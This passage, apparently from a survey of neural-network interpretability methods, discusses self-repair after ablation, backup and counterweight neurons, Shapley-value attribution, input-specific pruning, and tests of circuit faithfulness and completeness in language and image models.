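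Part of the repair came from normalisation, which divides the final vector by its size. Removing a head usually makes that vector shorter, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the vector shrinks by about 2%. The remaining 14.5 grows to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Replacing the head's output with zeros tends to change the vector's size the most, so some of the apparent repair depends on how the head is removed.

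Individual neurons can also compensate for the removal of an attention head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last layer often compensated for 10% or more of the direct effect of the head that Rushing and Nanda tested. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens.

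The amount of repair can also depend on the model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. The models again had to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The researchers removed attention heads that retrieve this name and compared the models at the point where this removed 0.5 logits of direct effect. The model with 410 million weights repaired about 0.55 logits, so its preference for the right name ended up slightly stronger than before. In the model with 12 billion weights, the preference remained about 0.38 logits weaker.

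Much of the difference came from heads that lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. These heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the small model could regain much more of the logit when they subtracted less. Comparing removal scores between models can therefore be misleading, because on this task heads with the same direct effect would get a score near zero in one model and a substantial score in another.

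### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair usually comes from a component that was already opposing the removed part, rather than from a spare that switches on when the main part fails. Removing the part takes away what that component was opposing.

They studied four language models that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal from these neurons in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1), through the midpoint between the values for a true and a false version of the statement (λ = 0), to the value for the opposite version (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the right verdict. A spare part that switches on would contribute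 nothing until the signal fell below some level. A counterweight would respond in proportion:

contribution = constant + γ × λ

For 68 of the 81 neurons and other small parts tested, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between. In 52 cases γ was negative, which makes the part a counterweight. The contribution of one late neuron in Gemma 2 rose from −2.1, opposing the right verdict, to +3.9 as the signal was weakened and reversed, because opposing a signal that favoured the wrong verdict helped the right one.

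This is strong evidence for counterweights on this task, but it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose weights were linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The straight line also holds only for signals within the normal range.

The distinction affects both kinds of score. Suppose A adds 1 to the logit. If a later neuron B is a pure backup, it might add nothing while A's contribution is above 0.6, and make up the shortfall below that. If B is a counterweight, it might always subtract 0.6 times A's contribution. The table gives each score as the resulting fall in the logit:

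| | Direct effect of A | First-order estimate for A | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B is a counterweight | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The first-order estimate accounts for B when it is a counterweight, because even a slight change in A changes what B subtracts. If B is a backup, a slight change in A leaves B inactive, so the estimate misses B's effect and is too high for A. Two neurons that back each other up by saturating the output cause the opposite error, as in the example with a logit of 8, where the estimate was far too low. Redundancy can therefore make a gradient-based score too high or too low, depending on where in the network it arises.

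A part's high gradient score and low removal score may both be informative. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested small transformers that reverse or sort sequences. Early parts often had high gradient scores, although removing them one at a time did little damage. Removing them together did 14 times as much damage as the single removals predicted. Ye calls these parts "bloats" and treats their high gradient scores as a failure of the method, but it would be wrong to conclude that the parts were useless, because the network needed some of them even though each was replaceable on its own.

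### Finding a backup

In the backup case, B scores zero by either method, as does a neuron with no function. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that this problem is general by constructing a network in which a backup and a useless part have the same activation, gradient and removal effect. No score that uses only these measurements of the intact network can distinguish the two.

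Their solution is to remove the main parts first. For each remaining part, they measure the effect of removing it from the intact network and from the network without the main parts, and then take the difference:

backup score of B = effect of removing B when A is missing − effect of removing B when A is present

In the table, this is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The score includes B's interactions with every subset of the removed parts, so those subsets don't need to be tested separately. Computing it takes about twice as many forward passes as ordinary single removals.

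Gong and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had found three main attention heads that supply the right name in the Mary and John task, along with eight backup heads. Removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads were already contributing 0.57 directly, and this rose to 1.68 after the removal. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their single effects.

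Scoring methods can be compared by how often they rank a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give 50%. Single removal gave 60%, attribution patching 65%, and the new score 94%. But the new score depends on knowing which heads to remove first, so it can find the backups for a mechanism only if that mechanism is already known. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%.

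Rushing and Nanda suggest that repair is less of a problem for researchers who only want to know which parts matter. A few parts are usually much more important than the rest, so they still stand out even after substantial repair. Removal scores are more likely to mislead for borderline parts and for parts whose removal the model compensates for almost completely.

### The Shapley value

Another approach is to score a neuron in every possible combination with the others and take an average. Imagine starting with all neurons removed and putting them back one at a time in a random order. Each neuron changes performance by some amount when it returns. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

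Shapley value of neuron i = average of [V(S with i) − V(S)]

Here S is the set of neurons restored before neuron i, and V is the network's performance with only those neurons. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members.

If either A or B is enough, whichever neuron is restored first raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. If both are needed, whichever is restored second adds 1, and each again has a value of ½. In the saturated example, restoring the first neuron lowers the loss by 0.675 and restoring the second lowers it by 0.0178, so each gets the average, 0.346. Unlike single-removal scores, the Shapley values add up to the effect of removing both neurons.

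The Shapley value is the only score with all of these properties:

- The scores add up to the total effect.
- A neuron that never changes performance gets zero.
- Two neurons that are interchangeable in every combination get the same score.
- If you add two measures of performance, the scores add too.

In the pure cases, however, a neuron scores ½ whether it has a backup, needs a partner or works independently. Computing the score more accurately doesn't help, because any score that divides the total effect and treats interchangeable neurons equally must give each of the two neurons half. To distinguish the cases, you need to report the interaction as well.

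Suppose also that A produced an answer while B was inactive, and that B would have become active only if A were removed. Whether we remove A, B, both or neither, performance is the same as for any other pair in which either neuron is enough. B therefore gets half the credit for an answer it did nothing to produce. That may be reasonable when describing what the network could do, but it is a poor explanation of how the network produced this answer.

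Researchers used Shapley values in lesion studies before applying them to large artificial networks. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced a method that uses the effects of disabling several parts of a brain or network at once to work out what each part contributes. Neuroscientists still use this method. For example, *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies it to 150 areas of the brain.

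Fakhar and Hilgetag used the same method on their Space Invaders network, with 1,000 random orders. The neuron whose removal had made little difference ranked as the most important. They also scored the connections and found that this neuron's importance came mainly from the loop, while a connection from one of the inputs to the neuron had a negative value.

### Neuron Shapley

A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets of neurons. For the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, that number has more than 5,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made the calculation feasible by estimating the filters' Shapley values and concentrating on the filters with the highest ones. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean and did not retrain the network.

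Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the filters in a random order, remove them one after another, and record how much performance drops each time. Each drop is one sample of that filter's Shapley value.
2. Stop once performance falls below a set threshold, and count the remaining drops as zero.
3. Repeat with new orders, keeping an average and a margin of error for each filter.
4. Stop sampling a filter once its margin of error shows that it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. Finish when this is true of every filter.

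Step 4 comes from research on "multi-armed bandits", the problem of finding the best of several slot machines without wasting too many plays on the bad ones. Ghorbani and Zou measured its benefit on a smaller network, which has 2,976 filters and classifies faces by gender. Plain sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter, while their method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters and produced nearly the same ranking. Stopping early in each order saved almost another factor of ten.

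This still takes much more computation than single removals, which need one measurement per filter. If Llama's 458,752 neurons needed 10,000 samples each, scoring them for a single prompt would take about 530 days at 10 milliseconds per pass without stopping early. Removing each neuron once would take 76 minutes.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change its accuracy. So the method found a small group of filters that the network needs. But the comparison with random filters is an easy test, and it doesn't show that ranking filters by Shapley value is better than ranking them by single removals.

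A NeurIPS reviewer of *Neuron Shapley* (2020) wrote that averaging can hide how neurons depend on each other, so a neuron with a value of zero may still play a significant role. The reviewer also questioned a comparison with conductance, because Ghorbani and Zou had used 25,000 images to compute Shapley values but only 100 for conductance, too few to cover all 1,000 classes.

An example from Ghorbani and Zou's own paper shows how this can happen. Two neurons help if both are present or both are absent, and do harm if only one is present. Suppose performance is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Adding back the first neuron lowers performance by 1, and adding back the other raises it by 1. Averaged over both orders, each neuron scores zero, although removing either one from the intact network drops performance to 0. Another reviewer pointed to the Banzhaf interaction index, a measure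 from game theory that scores pairs, but a large network has so many pairs that this is even harder to compute.

### Averaging over damaged networks

Perhaps the most serious objection to Shapley values as explanations is that they mostly describe networks very different from the intact one. When filters are removed in random order, each filter is equally likely to come at any position. For Inception-v3, only 1% of a filter's samples come from networks missing fewer than 1% of the other filters. The typical sample comes from a network missing half of them.

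In practice, many of those networks don't work at all, and removing a filter from them counts as causing no drop in performance. Since stopping early saved almost nine tenths of the computation, performance was probably negligible for most of each removal order. If so, a filter's Shapley value depends mainly on what it contributes while performance is falling. Replacing filters with their means makes performance fall less abruptly, but the remaining filters still receive combinations of inputs that never occurred in training.

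Damaged networks are relevant for finding backup neurons, which matter only when something else is missing, and for engineers who plan to remove many neurons. But if the question is why the intact network gave a particular answer, most of the samples come from a different network. The neuron in the Space Invaders network has a high Shapley value because it matters in many damaged versions, yet its low single-removal score is the right prediction for the intact network. Removing a specific group first, as Gong and colleagues do, gives a score that is easier to interpret because it is clear which damaged network it describes.

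### Current uses

Shapley values take a lot of computation, so some researchers have scored larger parts instead. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied them to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy on a set of simple tasks by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. On school mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts with the lowest values lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing a single expert with a high value lowered it by a similar amount, and removing the 40 experts with the highest values reduced it to zero.

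Dixit and colleagues also scored single neurons in small networks that read handwritten digits, and found that training affects how well neurons can compensate for the loss of others. In networks with 200 hidden neurons trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 most important neurons reduced accuracy to chance. In networks trained without the penalty, accuracy after the same removal was about 50%, because the computation was spread over more neurons.

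Another use is continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in succession without forgetting the earlier ones. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, compute Shapley values after each task with a version of Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm. They freeze the weights of the highest-scoring filters and train the others on the next task. Giving backups and partners equal credit helps here because single-removal scores would be zero for two backups, so neither would be frozen and later training could overwrite both.

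With ImageNet split into ten tasks, Vahedifar and colleagues report an accuracy of 41.3%, against 38.4% for the next-best method that stores no old images. Their table of computing requirements lists their method at 39.4% for what appears to be the same experiment, which would reduce the lead to one percentage point. When the network was told which task each image belonged to, the lead was larger, 57.8% to 51.4%. The two methods differ in more than how they choose filters, so Shapley values may not explain the whole improvement. Vahedifar and colleagues' method took about 1.24 times as much computation as the competing one, and they warn that estimating the values could become a bottleneck in very large models.

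## Small sets of neurons offered as the explanation of a decision

Scoring every neuron in Llama produces a list of 458,752 scores, which is too long to serve as an explanation, so researchers usually present a small set of neurons. They score the neurons for one input, keep the highest-scoring ones, remove all the others at once and check whether the network still gives its original answer. If it does, they offer the remaining neurons as the explanation of the decision.

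This test can detect redundant neurons that single removals miss. If either of two neurons is enough for the answer, removing them one at a time gives both a score of zero, but a set that contains neither will fail the test. However, the test only shows what the set can do once the rest of the network is gone, and the intact network may have produced the answer by other means.

### Pruning a network for a single input

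Ordinary pruning removes neurons that a network can spare on all its data. PruneGrad, a method from Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, removes those it can spare on one image. The goal is to find the set S, of at most K neurons, that minimises

|output with only S − original output|

The method can't try every set of neurons because there are far too many, so it makes two approximations. It treats the effect of removing many neurons as the sum of their separate effects, and it estimates each effect by the first-order score |h × g|. It then keeps the K neurons with the highest scores. A "neuron" here is a filter's activation at one position in the image, so the method can keep a filter at a dog's ear and remove it everywhere else.

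Khakzar and colleagues could remove about half of these activations without changing the output. Many of them were probably already zero, as activations often are with ReLU. In a 50-layer classifier, they could remove about 70% if they let the output change by 15% on average.

They used the pruned network to find the important pixels, by computing the slope of its output with respect to each pixel, and didn't present the remaining 30% as an explanation. The whole procedure takes two backward passes. On the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), these pixels were more informative than those found from the slopes of the full network, but pruning 95% of the activations made the results worse again.

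Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, prune weights for a single image instead of neurons:

1. Make altered copies of the image by cropping it, changing its colours and masking parts of it.
2. Run the copies through the network and record the inputs and outputs of every layer.
3. In each layer, find a much smaller set of weights that turns the recorded inputs into nearly the same outputs.

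The remaining weights can take new values, as in Optimal Brain Surgeon, so the pruned network is different from the original. Moakhar and colleagues therefore had to check that what they learned from it was also true of the original. They trained a classifier to give a wrong label whenever a certain emoji appeared in a photograph, so they knew which pixels had caused the decision. They used ten existing methods to map the important pixels. The chance that a map ranked an emoji pixel above a pixel elsewhere was 91.0% on average with the full network and 96.6% with the pruned one.

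They had used such emojis to choose how much to prune each layer, which may have helped. They tested a faster version on ordinary photographs by adding pixels to a blank image, the most important first, and measuring how quickly the network became confident. Eight of the ten methods improved, but the average score rose only from 44.2 to 47.2.

They also showed volunteers a synthetic image that strongly activates one of the classifier's output neurons, and asked which of two regions of a photograph activates the same neuron. The volunteers chose the expected region 56.7% of the time when the synthetic image came from the full network and 69.8% when it came from the pruned one. Another explanation method, applied to the full network, determined the expected region, so some of the expected answers could be wrong.

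Both methods use pruning to make some other explanation clearer. Moakhar and colleagues say that SPADE is not designed to reveal the pathway by which a neuron became active. It prunes each layer separately, so the weights left in one layer may not connect to those left in the next.

### The right output from the wrong neurons

Other researchers have treated the pruned network as the explanation. A 2018 method called distillation guided routing gives each neuron a gate, then trains the gates to close wherever possible without changing the network's output for one image. It could remove about 87% of the neurons in VGG-16, an image classifier. The remaining neurons are called the critical path for that image.

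*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the PruneGrad researchers, shows why this doesn't follow. Removing an active neuron can switch on a neuron that was inactive on the original image, so the pruned network may get its answer from neurons that had nothing to do with the original one.

A network with four neurons is enough to show this. On some input, A has an activation of 3 and B has an activation of 2. They feed two later neurons, C and D, which use the ReLU curve:

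C = ReLU(A)

D = ReLU(1.5 × B − 2 × A)

output = C + D

| | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A and C removed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the intact network, A produces the whole output by acting through C. D is inactive, and B affects only D. If you remove A and C, D switches on as a backup and the output is still exactly 3. Someone who saw only the pruned network would conclude that B and D had produced the original output.

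To show that this can happen in a real classifier, Khakzar and colleagues built a pruning algorithm that deliberately looks for such sets:

1. Score every neuron by |h × g|.
2. Remove the neurons with the lowest scores, but never one whose score is exactly zero.
3. Score the remaining neurons again and repeat until few enough are left.

The algorithm goes wrong because of the exception in its second step. Inactive neurons score zero, so an ordinary procedure would delete them first. This one keeps them and deletes the weakest active neurons instead. Each deletion changes the output as little as possible, as the pruning goal requires, but some of the inactive neurons become active as the deletions proceed.

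Khakzar and colleagues ran the method on VGG-16 with 1,000 photographs and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons they kept had been inactive on the original photograph.

The 69% figure proves that preserving the output is not enough to identify the neurons that produced it. It doesn't measure how often ordinary pruning goes wrong, because the algorithm was designed to fail. Distillation guided routing, which was not designed to fail, had a milder form of the same problem. When all its gates started fully open, about 8% of the neurons it kept had been inactive in the original network, and the share was higher when the gates started at random values.

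Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that maximise the output of a network with 98% of its neurons removed. For a photograph of figs, the neurons chosen by their method produced an image of figs. The neurons chosen by pruning produced something like noise, unless the pruning method was distillation guided routing started with open gates.

### Selection by contribution

Their remedy is to score all the neurons once, in the intact network, using either |h × g| or integrated gradients with 50 steps, and keep the highest-scoring ones. Both scores are multiples of the activation h, so an inactive neuron always scores zero and can't enter the set. In the example, A and C get the full credit and D gets none. PruneGrad is also safe, because it scores neurons once and deletes those with a score of zero first.

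Khakzar and colleagues also froze the other neurons at their original activations instead of removing them, so that none could switch on. The output is then automatically correct, so it is no longer evidence for the selected set. They therefore judged the set by the pixels it responds to. On small photographs and on photographs of birds, these pixels did much better on ROAR than pixels scored directly by the same two formulas. This is good evidence that the selected neurons respond to informative parts of the image, but a retrained network may use those parts differently from the original.

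The remedy assumes that an activation of zero means a feature is absent and that an absent feature contributes nothing. Khakzar and colleagues argue that this is more reasonable for neurons than for pixels, since a black pixel can be part of an object. They also prove that an inactive neuron has a Shapley value of zero when the values are computed only over neurons in its own layer. Removing other neurons in that layer can't activate it, so an inactive backup neuron gets no credit. It can get half the credit when Shapley values are computed across layers.

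But an inactive neuron can be part of the reason for a decision. Suppose a neuron detects dogs and lowers the logit of "cat" by its activation. Its activation is 0 on a photograph of a cat and averages 2 over all photographs. Replacing the activation with zero changes nothing, so the neuron scores 0. Replacing it with the mean lowers the logit of "cat" by 2, because the absence of a dog had helped the network to decide. Whether the neuron belongs in the explanation therefore depends on which replacement value the decision is compared against. Leaving out inactive neurons is also harder in models like Llama, whose activation function rarely gives exactly zero, so there is no clear line between active and inactive neurons.

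### Faithfulness and completeness

In work on language models, such a set is called a circuit, and it often includes the connections between its members. Researchers usually test a circuit in two ways: they remove everything else, and they remove the circuit itself. Arora and colleagues use these definitions:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(everything) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(nothing)) / (m(everything) − m(nothing))

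Here m is a measure of performance, such as the average logit difference, when only the parts in brackets work normally and all other parts are fixed at their average activations. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness scores are better.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 when every part is replaced. A difference of 3.6 with only the circuit working then gives a faithfulness of 0.9, and a difference of 0.2 with only the rest of the model working gives a completeness of 0.05.

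The second number, completeness, detects backups. If A and B are each enough for the answer, the set containing only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst possible value, because B still produces the answer when A is removed. In the network with four neurons, with zero as the replacement, the misleading set of B and D also has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness reveals the problem, since removing B and D leaves the output at 3 and completeness is therefore 1.

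The true set, A and C, fails in the same way because B and D take over when A and C are removed. Adding either B or D makes the set pass both tests, even though neither contributed to the original answer. Failing the completeness test therefore shows that a set is missing something, but not whether the missing part contributed to the original decision.

The results also depend on seemingly minor details of the test, as *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) notes. When a circuit consists of connections, the test can keep only those connections, or keep every connection that leaves a selected part. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the second, looser test raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

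### A few hundred neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues applied these measures to subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and has to prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, then tested the highest-scoring neurons on 40 new pairs.

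With RelP, the method that needs only one backward pass, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Each neuron is counted separately at each token, so for a five-token prompt this is 200 out of 2.3 million. These neurons were only part of the computation, however. The test replaced only MLP neurons, so every attention head kept working and could still carry information from the subject to the verb.

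The connections are harder to reduce to a small number. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%, which is too many to read in a diagram.

So few neurons are enough partly because the measure covers only the choice between two forms of a verb, and average activations can supply whatever the sentences have in common. Predicting ordinary text takes many more neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, kept the most active neurons in each layer at each token, set the others to zero and allowed the loss to rise by 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. The largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. Choosing neurons by importance instead of activation might reduce these numbers.

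### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also looked for the steps of an inference. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They scored the neurons of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on this question. They excluded 12 neurons by hand and kept every other neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total for the model's top five answers, which left 257.

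Another team had already used a language model to describe what activates each of Llama's neurons. With the help of these descriptions, Arora and colleagues picked out 23 neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | not given |
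| Say a capital | 4 | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's answer. Scaling any group except "state" changed the leading answer in the way the group's label suggested. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but of other states.

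One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 questions of this kind. Arora and colleagues could make the model answer most of them with the state instead of the capital by changing only that neuron's activation.

These results support the idea that the model finds the state first and then its capital, and that small groups of neurons carry out the two steps. They are weaker evidence that the 23 neurons explain the answer. The researchers chose them from the 257 because their descriptions made sense. The other 234 also had high scores, but the explanation leaves them out. Multiplying an activation by −4 can also produce values that never occur naturally. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

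### How much of a set is necessary

Removing a set of neurons can change a model's answer even if most of the set is unnecessary. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives an example with a riddle about *The Lion King*. The language model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" with a probability of 0.91 when 18 random neurons are removed. Removing a particular set of 18 instead lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, and the model answers "Simba".

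Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a group needs. The 32-billion-weight model didn't fit on the available hardware, so Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

The first experiment used multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, and the answer depended on that constant, so the 27% drop doesn't show that they encode knowledge about capitals. A comparison with random neurons can't detect this, because random neurons rarely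 supply a constant that affects the answer so much.

The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz set 12 neurons to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step, "Who is the main character?" This made three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

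The whole group was rarely necessary to change the answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed it had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because many different small changes can overturn a small lead.

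Part of the effect also came from disruption alone. Activations from an unrelated two-step question contained nothing about Simba, but they also removed most of the right answer's lead.

Facts may generally depend on larger sets of neurons than these. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

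### Different sets that pass the same tests

A circuit that does well on both faithfulness and completeness may not be the only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that can solve the Mary and John task alone. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Either set alone gave the right name every time. With either set removed, the model gave the right name about 46% of the time, no better than guessing between the two names.

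Chen and colleagues' experiments don't fully establish their conclusion that the model has several mechanisms for the task, all part of its normal operation. The search looks for any set that gives the right answer once about 96% of the connections are set to zero, which is the same kind of goal that Khakzar and colleagues showed to be misleading. One or both sets may solve the task in a way the intact model doesn't. The result does show that passing the usual tests doesn't establish a circuit as the only explanation.

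The problem also occurs in small models. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute "exclusive or". Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations.

### One example and the whole task

An explanation of a single decision is more useful if it also helps with similar decisions. Li and Subramani tested whether explanations do so in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task, multiple-choice questions about colours mentioned in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

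For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest scores. The task's circuit consists of the neurons that appear in at least half of these sets. They then calculated two quantities:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's set that belongs to the task's circuit.
- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

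They did the same for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, with both EAP-IG and RelP:

| Parts | Scoring method | Reuse (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent from one example to the next, but they are not very specific to the task. Removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks, so removing any one circuit also removes whole blocks that the other tasks need.

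Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific to their task, but they cover only about 4% of the neurons that score highly on a typical example. In the study's smallest model by neuron count, which has 229,376 neurons, an example's high-scoring set contains about 22,900, of which only about 900 would belong to the task's circuit. Removing a task's circuit typically reduced accuracy by about half of its original value, beyond the reduction from removing the same number of random neurons. On the Mary and John task, however, removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged. Earlier work had traced that task mainly to attention heads.

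A set of 10% of the neurons also includes many with small scores, and their ranking may be partly noise. But Li and Subramani found much lower reuse for neurons than for larger parts at every set size they tried, from 1% to 30%.

Naganna and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about arithmetic. They scored neurons in the later layers of Llama-3-8B separately for plain sums, word problems and computer code, and found a group that ranked highly in all three. With attention and the earlier layers intact, keeping only about 100 to 500 such neurons in each later layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction. Keeping random neurons instead preserved far less.

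When the model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the success to the failure. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. These neurons help produce the answer in the last layers, so copying their activations may simply copy the answer.

The two findings are compatible because Naganna and colleagues averaged the scores over many problems before ranking the neurons. Earlier research suggests that models do arithmetic with many specialised neurons, such as one that responds only when the result lies in a certain range. Suppose 1,000 neurons do all the addition and each helps with a tenth of the problems. Each problem then uses about 100 of them, but no neuron is used in half of the problems, so reuse by Li and Subramani's definition is zero. The correct explanations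 of two sums would then be quite different, and only the full set of 1,000 neurons would describe the task.

This can't explain why the neuron circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 16%. Their circuits of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by 23%, less than the 56% that Li and Subramani found between the circuits of two different tasks when they used EAP-IG for both. The choice of method therefore affected these circuits more than the choice of task did.

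But a low overlap doesn't prove that one of the methods is wrong. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one simple task, repeating a sequence of tokens, and varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and so did circuits from repeated runs on the same kind of token. But circuits found with one kind of token also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits gave at least 99% of the performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits for the two rules differed in both their connections and what they could do.

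## Tests of whether high scores mark the neurons that matter

When two scoring methods pick different neurons, you can test both by removing neurons in order of score. The network should keep working without the neurons a method scores lowest, but fail without the same number of those it scores highest.

Neither result means much without a control. Removing a tenth of the neurons may ruin a network whichever ones they are, so researchers also remove the same number at random. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) likens this to neuroscience, where researchers compare targeted brain lesions with random ones. The control is also useful when a removal seems to help, because almost any modest disturbance might improve a benchmark result by chance, as *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) notes.

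A random control can still make a poor scoring method look good. Suppose a method gives its 100 highest scores to neurons in the first layer, which the rest of the network depends on. Removing them will do more damage than removing 100 random neurons from across the network, even if the scores within that layer are random. A layer-matched control removes 100 random neurons from the first layer instead.

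The choice of layers matters in practice. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent prune a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights. The agent removed 12.5% to 15% of the MLP neurons with almost no loss on the chosen measure of quality. Standard methods such as Wanda did not meet the same quality limit when they removed an equal share from every layer.

### An audit of seven scores

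In July 2026, Eswar and colleagues tested seven scores this way on five language models with 1 to 12 billion weights. They zeroed rows of the models' weight matrices. Each row holds the weights that produce one number in the matrix's output. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 of these rows. Two thirds of them belong to MLP neurons, which have two rows each, and zeroing either row sets the neuron's activation to zero.

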